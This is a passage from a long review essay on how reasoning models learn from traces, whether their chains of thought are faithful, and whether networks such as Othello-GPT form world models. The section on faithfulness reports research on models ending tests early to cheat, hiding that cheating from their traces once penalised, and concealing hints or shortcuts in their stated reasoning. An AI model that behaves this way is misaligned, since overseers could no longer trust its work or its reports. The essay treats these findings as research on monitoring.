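Counting successes can't show what changed inside a model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason without retraining them. Byrnes relies on this study for his account of RLVR, in which a model can already use techniques such as backtracking and learns when to use them.

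The researchers studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RLVR alone, and four were trained on R1's traces. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained on traces and then with RLVR.

For each pair, they used the activity inside the network to sort the sentences of the reasoning model's traces into five to 15 kinds of move. They then looked for a direction that would trigger each move in the base model. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, which they could add to the base model's activations while it wrote.

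Finally, they had the base model write solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. The base model continued unaided when both models predicted the same next token. When their predictions differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of move to trigger, but the base model still generated the words. If the base model could already make these moves and lacked only the ability to tell when to use them, this help should bring its performance close to the reasoning model's.

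With help, base models often came close to their RLVR versions. On school mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with help, while its RLVR version scored 97.2%. The researchers intervened on only about 12% of the tokens. Across three mathematics tests, the help closed about 76% of the gap between base models and their RLVR versions, but only about 11% of the gap for models trained on traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, while fine-tuning on a teacher's traces gives it new ones.

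Some of this difference comes from comparing unlike models. The smallest model trained on R1's traces scored 93.4% on MATH500, while an RLVR model of the same size scored 58.6%, so the help had a much larger gap to close for the model trained on traces. The comparison is fairer at 32 billion parameters, where both kinds of reasoning model started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended above 95%. The difference is still large there, with the help closing 60% of the gap for the RLVR model and 15% for the one trained on traces.

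Knowing when to use each move may itself require a good grasp of the problem, however. The reasoning model chose a move at every disagreement. When the researchers chose the moves at random instead, the share of the gap they closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. For the two largest RLVR models, 40% to 51% of the gap remained on the harder tests. Either those models had learned something besides timing, or the method was too crude to capture all of it. The researchers admit a similar doubt about the low scores for models trained on traces. The traces may have taught new moves, or the search may only have failed to find the right directions in the base model.

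These results seem to conflict with those of Muennighoff and Ye, who found that fine-tuning on traces activates what a model already knows. The difference in dataset size may explain this. A few hundred traces can teach a model how to use its knowledge, while DeepSeek's 800,000 could teach it new methods. The larger base models in Venhoff's study also responded better to the help than the smaller ones, which suggests that they already knew more of the methods in R1's traces. The same dataset could therefore teach a small model new methods but mostly bring out existing ones in a large model.

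Current models have usually had both kinds of training. QwQ-32B, the only such model in the study, looked much more like the models trained on traces, with about 20% of its gap closed. If developers fine-tune a model on traces first, RLVR may be teaching it when to use reasoning strategies it learned from a teacher.

### Newer models

Studies of newer models provide less direct evidence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares models trained to think at length with ordinary instruction-tuned ones, at sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Three reasoning behaviours were much more common in the thinking models at every size. For other behaviours, the differences shrank as the models grew, and at 32 billion parameters the ordinary models did as well or better. Size and ordinary training can therefore produce some of what people associate with reasoning models, but apparently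 not all of it.

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, tried replacing a model's reasoning with written advice. They gave records of GPT-5.4-mini doing tasks with its reasoning mode off to another AI system, which wrote a guide of 40 to 130 lines on how to avoid the mistakes it found. They then added the guide to GPT-5.4-mini's instructions and kept reasoning off. On four sets of tasks, including household chores in a text game and customer service, the guide produced between 55% and more than 100% of the improvement that reasoning did.

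In one of the household tasks, the model had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Without the guide, it put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it, then looked around 20 times in a row until it ran out of moves. With the guide's instructions to use the fridge first and to stop repeating actions that did nothing, the model completed the task.

The model could carry out the right procedure once it was told to, so on such tasks much of its usual reasoning may go into working out the same few rules each time. But the guide also contained information about the game that the model may not have had, so its success doesn't show that it already had the knowledge. The guide fell furthest short of the model's own reasoning in telecom support, where the right action depends on a long chain of details about one customer's phone and plan. On those tasks, the model succeeded 19% of the time without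 help, 33% with the guide and 45% with its own reasoning.

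## Does the content of the traces matter?

If a thousand traces mainly bring out abilities a model already has, the traces may not need to be correct. Several groups have tested this by training models on traces with deliberate faults. In the most extreme test, researchers paired every problem with a trace from a different problem, and the networks mostly did as well as before or better.

### Mazes with the wrong working

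In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose mazes on a 30 by 30 grid because they wanted traces that a program could check line by line. This is practically impossible with the long English traces of a model such as R1. The network receives the walls, a start and a goal, and has to write a path. Any path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest.

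The traces came from the search algorithm A*, which keeps an "open list" of cells it could visit next and gives each cell *n* a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*).

Here *g* is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 1) and the goal at (4, 3). The cell at (2, 1) is one step from the start and at least four from the goal, so it scores 1 + 4 = 5. The cell at (0, 1) scores 1 + 6 = 7. A* takes the cell with the lowest score from the open list, closes it, adds its free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it closes the goal. Each line of the trace records that A* has created or closed a cell, with the cell's coordinates, *g* and *h*.

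Because A* has exact rules, the researchers could write a checker that replays a trace. It rejects any trace that, for example, enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace if the model then gives a path that differs from the one the trace found.

The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from random starting weights and only on mazes. The first training set had 500,000 mazes without loops, in which only one route connects any two cells. A network trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of this type, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. A network trained on the answers alone solved 10.0%.

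The researchers then shuffled the traces among the problems, so each example contained a maze, an A* search of an unrelated maze, and the correct path through the first maze. A network trained on these swapped traces solved 83.3% of the mazes, although none of its traces was valid. The table shows the percentage of mazes each network solved.

| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
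|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops, many short dead ends | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with open chambers | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Walls placed at random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

A second training set, with randomly placed walls, produced a wider gap. On new mazes of that type, the network trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%. On caves, which neither had seen in training, they solved 62.1% and 95.4%. The networks trained on swapped traces also scored higher when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights.

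RLVR did not reliably make the traces more valid. It raised the accuracy of the random-wall network trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The network trained on correct traces of loopless mazes still produced almost entirely valid traces as it improved. The reward depended only on the path, so it did not penalize invalid traces.

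### Why irrelevant traces might do no harm

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that valid traces and correct answers are only loosely connected, but their counts suggest a closer connection in the networks trained on correct traces. Across the five types of maze, the loopless-maze network wrote an invalid trace 57% of the time, and it followed only about 3% of those traces with a correct path. The random-wall network followed about 10% of its invalid traces with a correct path. Part of the explanation is that unfamiliar mazes cause errors in both the trace and the path. But we would also expect this pattern if these networks derived the path from their traces, because one error in a long trace could then make the path wrong.

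A network trained on swapped traces can't work this way. Its trace has no information about the maze it has to solve, so it must learn to find the path from the maze's description, and errors in the trace do no harm. This would explain how swapped traces can give better results than correct ones. A network trained on a mixture may have no way to determine whether its trace is reliable, which would also explain why accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the researchers swapped a larger share of the traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct.

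Performance was still far better with swapped traces than with no traces. One possible reason is that predicting an A* search of the wrong maze still teaches the network how grids work, since adjacent cells have adjacent coordinates and distances grow one step at a time. Another is that writing a trace gives the network thousands of extra passes to compute before it answers. Traces of meaningless filler would provide the extra passes without the geometry, so comparing them with swapped traces would show which matters more.

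### Damaged traces in a larger model

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 correct traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training on versions of the data damaged in many different ways. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
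|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

The researchers conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, and three AIME problems accounted for 2.5 of those points. Shuffling the steps removed all the benefit of training. The model trained on shuffled traces began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider.

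This contrast depends partly on the amount of damage. When the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced only a third of the steps, the average stayed between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as with wrong answers. The worst result in the table comes from a change to content. Shuffling also destroys the order in which results depend on one another, which is part of what an argument means and is close to what Fodor called the structure of a problem. If training works only when the steps follow from one another, models may be learning more than a writing style from the traces.

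The results for random digits have a simple explanation. A random digit has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the researchers randomise 70% of the digits, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7% of the time, so a network that can work out the right digit from the context still does best by predicting it. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, and the network can learn only to write random numbers.

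Random errors largely cancel out over a dataset, but a consistent error would not. If every trace omitted the carry step, the most likely digit would often be wrong. None of the changes in the table introduced a consistent false rule, so we can't tell from these results whether false content would teach a model false mathematics.

### Style with and without the right answer

In *Style over Substance*, Philip Lippmann and Jie Yang tried to copy the style of reasoning traces. They analysed 17,000 successful traces and found that nearly all contained several kinds of turning point, such as "Wait" or "What if". They then told GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write traces with such turning points, and kept about 18,000 that reached the right answer.

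Fine-tuning on these imitations raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 46.7%, compared with 53.3% for real traces from R1. GPT-4o, which wrote the imitations, scored 16.7% with the same instructions. Qwen probably didn't get its mathematics from the traces, since it scored so much higher than the model that wrote them. It seems to have learned from them a way of working that let it use mathematics it already knew.

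Next, Lippmann and Yang altered the imitations to end in wrong answers. The model's score on AIME fell to 26.7%, still above the 20.0% it reached when trained on questions and answers without traces. On MATH500, the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 36.4% before training, 64.2% after training on the imitations and 48.2% after training on the altered ones. In both cases, traces with wrong answers still helped, but the wrong endings removed more than half of the gain from the imitations.

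The altered traces still reason correctly until they reach the answer, so Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. Using wrong answers reduced performance less in the study by Li, Cao and colleagues, perhaps because their wrong answers came from the teacher's own failed attempts, which may have gone wrong in only one place.

Training on correct content can also fail if the content lacks the style. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained their model on ordinary short solutions, which rarely include backtracking, its average score fell from 56.7% to about 44%.

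### Where correct content helps

Valmeekam and colleagues used small networks trained only on mazes so that they could control everything the networks learned. Such networks may be a poor guide to large language models, because their vocabulary is 944 tokens that appeared only in mazes during training. A word in a trace already means something to a pretrained model, in the sense that the model has learned how people use it. Valmeekam and colleagues also repeated the test with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, using traces in structured English.

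After fine-tuning on 50,000 loopless mazes, Qwen3-8B solved at least 98% of new mazes of the same type, whichever traces it had trained on. On harder mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 78.2% after training on answers alone and 76.6% after training on swapped traces. All the correct paths it produced after training on correct traces came with valid traces. On caves, training on answers alone worked best, at 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones.

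The researchers read these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, since the model improved greatly on most mazes even when trained on swapped traces. But training with swapped traces worked no better than training on answers alone, whereas in the small networks swapped traces had made an enormous difference. Perhaps the small networks needed maze traces of some kind to learn what a grid is, while Qwen3-8B had already learned this. The researchers mention that its pretraining data may have included maze problems, so that it only needed to learn the format.

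Even correct traces don't always help. William Tong and Ege Çakar trained models on more than 23 million logic statements for the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026). Traces helped when a task had many varied problems that each took a few steps. When the problems were similar and each took many steps, models that answered directly did better by up to 50 percentage points. Tong and Çakar suggest that a long trace dilutes the information the model needs for its answer.

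### What wrong traces imply about world models

If wrong traces trained every model as well as right ones, something other than the written steps would have to produce the answer. A network that writes out a search of a different maze, yet still gives the right path for 83% of mazes it has never seen, must find that path internally. An internal map of the maze is one way to do this. Evidence that seems to show shallow imitation is therefore compatible with a world model, and may even make one more likely.

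The network could also be using a narrower method, such as ruling out every dead end. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the correct route, but in an open cave it leaves many routes, so it would not find a path. The network trained on swapped traces of loopless mazes solved only 11.7% of caves and 0.2% of mazes with random walls, which suggests it had learned a method like this instead of a general model of walls and movement.

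Training on correct traces did not reliably produce a general method either. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another network to write A* traces, using mazes whose traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. A program running A* would have solved them all, so the network had not fully learned the algorithm.

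These results are therefore mainly evidence against reading a trace as an explanation, a reading Kambhampati has argued against more generally. They also count against any version of the imitation account in which a model gets its answers by copying valid steps. They don't show that the tokens of a trace play no part in producing the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that a trace carries the state of a computation from one pass of the network to the next, and that the trace's meaning in English may not reveal what that state is. On this view, "the ball is now under C" might store the ball's position or something no reader would guess.

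### Whether a trace shows how the model got its answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if its steps match how the model actually reached its answer. To test this, Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short, inserted mistakes and reworded sentences, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably hadn't depended on the part they altered. They also suggested that a careful-sounding trace might improve the answer by prompting the model to imitate a more careful person, even if the steps aren't how the model reached it.

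An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in newer models, because a model may correct an inserted mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly withstood changes to their traces, though changes of style affected them. The changes also considerably affected how efficiently the models reasoned, which suggests that they didn't simply ignore the text.

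Other experiments plant a hint in the question, so that researchers know what influenced the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. This rate can vary greatly with the type of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

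Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts. They gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for models that kept giving the same answer to both. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example trace, it compared the hemispheres. With the places reversed, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example trace for that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

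The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one question than on the other, and its errors leaned towards the answer, yes or no, that it generally favoured on questions of that kind. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which had two such pairs. The researchers accept that a change of wording might make a model recall different facts, in which case the trace could accurately reflect its reasoning even if those facts were wrong. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument without changing its facts. Probes could also partly predict the bias from the model's activations before the model had written any of the trace.

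These rates are low, and Arcuschin and colleagues say that most responses remain faithful. But their test detects only large and systematic contradictions, so a trace can pass it and still leave out most of the computation.

They found another kind of unfaithfulness in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, found that it didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but in a separate conversation the same model judged the step from that one failed attempt to its general conclusion invalid.

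These shortcuts recurred too often on the same problems to be random slips. When the researchers had models retry problems on which they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new attempts contained one, compared with 18.8% overall. Since the written argument didn't justify the answer, the model must have reached it in some other way. The trace doesn't show whether the model guessed from how such problems usually turn out or did some real mathematics internally that it didn't write down.

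In all three pairs the researchers compared, models with extended thinking took fewer shortcuts than those without it. More recent evidence is patchy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many further cases without planted hints, including traces that leave out important parts of a decision. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports don't cover it systematically. The same paper cites an outside evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues as a way to compare developers.

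An unfaithful trace can still be informative. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by ending the tests early. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of this cheating, while one also given its traces caught 95%. In another experiment, OpenAI penalised a model during training for traces that mentioned cheating. The model still cheated, though less often, and its traces no longer mentioned the cheating.

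## What can be found inside the models

A written trace can leave out most of what a network computes, so researchers also look for world models in its activations. The most widely cited case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*.

### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a player has to keep track of each disc's current colour to know which moves are legal.

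Othello-GPT's input is a list of squares in the order of play, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the board or the colours of the pieces. Each of the 60 playable squares is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. The network has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

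There are far too many possible games to memorise, but the researchers checked for memorisation anyway. Every game begins with one of four moves, so they trained another network without any of the games that begin with one of them, C5. On sequences it had never seen, this network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Some of the same positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the training data contained only the moves.

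The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, misread at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they misread in an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, misread only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer.

Mitchell was not impressed at the time. Othello-GPT's activations might contain only a compressed list of moves, and a nonlinear probe trained on correct boards could have computed the board from that list. The researchers had a partial answer, since the same kind of probe misread about 26% of squares in the untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. But training could have made the list of moves easier for the probe to read without creating a representation of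 the board.

### Changing the board inside the network

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, and only an intervention can show that the network uses it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore adjusted Othello-GPT's activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from a white disc to a black one. They then let the network finish its computation. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them.

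They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that legal play can't produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned from its training games which moves follow such boards. The result also weakens Mitchell's objection. If the probe had been computing the board by itself, adjusting activations to suit the probe would probably not have made the network predict the legal moves on the new board.

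The researchers also edited squares one at a time to see which ones a predicted move depended on. For the network trained on random games, these were nearly always the squares that made the move legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* takes this as evidence that the network represents the board as a connected whole rather than as 64 isolated facts.

### Mine and yours

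Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved the remaining doubt about nonlinear probes by changing the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (the current player's disc), "yours" (the opponent's disc) or "empty". These probes classified about 99.5% of squares correctly, whereas linear probes using the labels "black", "white" and "empty" had never exceeded about 75%.

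A little arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and separately stores +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when the two numbers match, so its colour is their product:

colour = owner × turn.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can add these numbers but can't multiply them. It therefore can't recover the colour from the activations, even though they contain both facts, but a small nonlinear probe can. On average, roughly half the board is empty, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would get about 75%, the same as the old score.

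The new labels also suit the game better. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" can use one set of rules for both. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to every other move, as a network would need to do to tell the players apart.

Editing the board also became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc the same way reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell changed her mind after this work and reports that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claims.

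The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does, however. From about halfway through a game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may be able to rely on simpler cues. Nanda and colleagues found that editing the internal board still changed the network's late-game moves as expected, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

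### A board computed from many local rules

None of this explains how the network computes the state of the board. A short program could compute it by replaying the game. After each move, it would check every line from the new disc and flip the opponent's discs up to the first disc of the player's own colour. The same few instructions would work anywhere on the board.

In 2024 a group of student researchers on a training programme examined individual neurons and found something much less tidy. In Mitchell's account, they concluded that Othello-GPT computes the board from "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board". One neuron follows roughly this rule:

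If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

This guess is reasonable because a disc played at A4, on the edge of the board, often traps discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, and then a single player owns all four. But the move may have been legal because it trapped discs along a diagonal, in which case the discs on this line may not have flipped. Other neurons then have to outweigh the mistake. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, a system of circles upon circles that predicted the planets' positions fairly well without a simple account of why they moved.

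The finding doesn't weaken the main evidence, because these rules compute the same board state that the probes read and the edits change. The network still represents the board and uses it, but it seems to lack the general rule for flipping discs. If a world model includes both the states and the rules of a domain, Othello-GPT has the states, but its version of the rules is closer to a long list of cases. The A4 rule wouldn't help it on a line at the other side of the board, so it has to learn that line separately.

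This also makes the success on unreachable boards less surprising. A board may be unreachable as a whole even though each of its lines is familiar, and local rules would still give the right answer. Mitchell's ten-by-ten board would be a harder test because the model would have no rules for the new squares.

The network's design may partly explain the untidy method. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this kind can't apply moves one after another, since that would take one layer per move. A game has up to 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to combine information from many moves at once. The lack of a neat replay algorithm may therefore reflect this design as much as what a network learns from prediction.

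### Later tests

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow rules too long for the trees to express, or no rules of this kind.

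They then tested whether the network uses these rules. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that the trees had linked to that pattern. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The network therefore does use the rules. But it usually still predicted the move with those neurons switched off, so it must have other ways to reach the same answer.

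Another project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes attention layers that copy each disc's colour from earlier moves. It suggests that the results may be mild evidence against the 2024 account of individual neurons.

The model's representation of the board is more orderly than the rules that compute it. The original linear probes had found a separate direction for each state of each square, with no link between the directions for "B4 is mine" and "C4 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions can be built from a vector for each square, a vector for each colour, and one matrix that combines them. These parts also reflect some of the board's geometry.

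Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested how abstract the representation is in *MetaOthello*. They trained a network on ordinary Othello mixed with a version in which the names of the squares were scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. When they rotated the network's activations at any layer but the last as it processed an ordinary game, it predicted the right moves under the scrambled names, so the network had learned a single representation of the board with two sets of labels.

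In another mixture, the second game had a different rule, under which only the outermost trapped discs changed colour. The network represented both boards in much the same way, with differences mainly on squares where the two rules were likely to give different results. A small circuit in the middle layers tracked which game was being played. When a sequence of moves was legal in both games, intervening on this circuit changed which game's moves the network favoured. Such a network can reuse its board with new names or a second set of rules, provided that it has trained on both. We can't tell from this experiment whether it could adapt to rules it has never seen.

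*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) looks for the rules more directly. It shows that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can separate legal from illegal moves and tell apart three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square or playing out of turn. The researchers haven't yet changed this information to see whether the network's moves change with it, so we don't know whether the network uses it to choose moves.

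### Mystery BlocksWorld

*Mechanistic Indicators* cautions that a network able to track an Othello board may not be able to track the wider world, which is open-ended and noisy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that larger models learn the board if they train on the game. But a general-purpose model faces a different task, because a user may describe an unfamiliar domain in the prompt and expect an answer without further training.

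Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* using BlocksWorld, an old planning problem in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The solver can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it, but can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the same logic but replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. "Pick up" may become "attack", and "block A is on block B" may become "A craves B". The prompt still states the rules, but the usual meanings of the words no longer help and may mislead.

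The table gives the share of 300 four-block puzzles that several models solved with the ordinary names and with one set of replacements.

| Model | Ordinary names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |

A perfect abstract reasoner would score the same in both columns, and none of these models came close. QwQ-32B's accuracy also varied greatly with the choice of words, from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of names. It did worst when the new words had their own consistent logic, such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest", and better when they had little to do with one another. Apparently, the wrong meanings interfered more when they were coherent.

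### How the renamed actions change during a trace

QwQ-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens on a typical renamed puzzle, more than four times as many as on an ordinary one. Kharlapenko and colleagues followed its representation of each action through these traces. At regular intervals, they averaged the activations at every recent mention of an action's name, then subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what was distinctive about that action at that stage.

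Early in a trace, the model's representation of "attack" had little in common with its representations of the words that meant "pick up" in other versions of the puzzle. They grew more similar until about 7,000 tokens in, around the point where the model typically stopped examining single actions and began to chain them into plans. Representations of different actions became less similar. Even in ordinary BlocksWorld, where "pick up" keeps its usual meaning, the model's representations gradually came to resemble those from the renamed puzzles. The model seems to have shifted from representing what the word usually means towards representing what the action does.

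This is still only a correlation, so the researchers injected the improved representations into the model. They took the representations from late in the traces of 40 puzzles the model had solved, and blended them into the activations for the action names early in its traces on 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. In the best cases, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, but the average gain was smaller.

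Some of the gain did not come from better representations. In the first ten layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, probably because they disrupted the misleading meanings of the words. From layer 20 onwards, the improved representations helped more than random vectors did. The best results came from representations averaged over all the sets of names. Averaging removes most of what is specific to "attack" or any other single word, so this result is good evidence that the useful part of the representations is abstract.

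Two further interventions support this. The model did better when the researchers replaced its representations of the actions with the averaged ones than when they assigned the same vectors to the wrong actions. When they subtracted the improved representations, accuracy fell by 2.9 points more than in a comparison with shuffled vectors. The effects are small, and the researchers can't explain why shuffled vectors also produced gains at some later layers.

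### How a trace can help to build a world model

In the most informative comparison, Kharlapenko and colleagues had QwQ-32B's base model read QwQ's traces. Its representations of the actions changed in much the same way as QwQ's, but a little more slowly. The ability to form these representations therefore doesn't come from training on reasoning, which instead gets the model to write the long traces in which they can form. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote only about 1,500 tokens on the renamed puzzles, so it finished long before the point where QwQ's representations settled.

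On this evidence, recorded reasoning and world models can be parts of one process. A model learns from traces to try each action in turn and work out its consequences. The text it writes accumulates examples of how each action behaves, and the network uses them to build a better representation of that action. The trace therefore has a more specific role than providing extra computing time.

It isn't clear how new the resulting model of the domain is. BlocksWorld appears often in training data, and in one version, where the names were random strings, QwQ recognised the puzzle and translated it back. The researchers excluded that version and saw no sign of recognition in the others. But QwQ may still have been attaching strange words to a model of blocks it had learned in pretraining. The study also measured only what QwQ represents about the actions, so it doesn't show whether QwQ keeps track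 of where each block is.

### Space, boxes and locks

Researchers have also looked for representations of space and state in general-purpose models. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports directions in a model's activations that correspond to spatial relations such as "right" or "above". When the researchers added one of these directions just before the model output an object's location, the answer matched the added direction 74.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because the added direction may only have made the word "right" more likely, without moving the object in any internal picture of the scene. In Othello, the researchers changed one disc and the network's output reflected the consequences for other squares.

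*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also found spatial information that affects a model's answers. Transferring activations from one problem to another moved the answers towards the first problem's layout. But the information was much harder to read in the last layers, and the model used largely different features for different kinds of spatial task. The researchers call this encoding "conditional and partial", and it falls some way short of a single map that the model can use for any question about a scene.

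Language models may also keep no running picture when a task doesn't require one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and asked what one box contained. They trained one set of probes to read where every object was and another to read only the contents of the box asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set was right less than 30% of the time about objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% by chance. The second was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

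The model gathered the relevant facts at the end, once the question had specified a box, instead of tracking the contents of every box as it read. The researchers suggest that the text makes this easy because it explicitly names each object and operation. In Othello, by contrast, the input doesn't include the discs that a move flips, so the network has to infer them.

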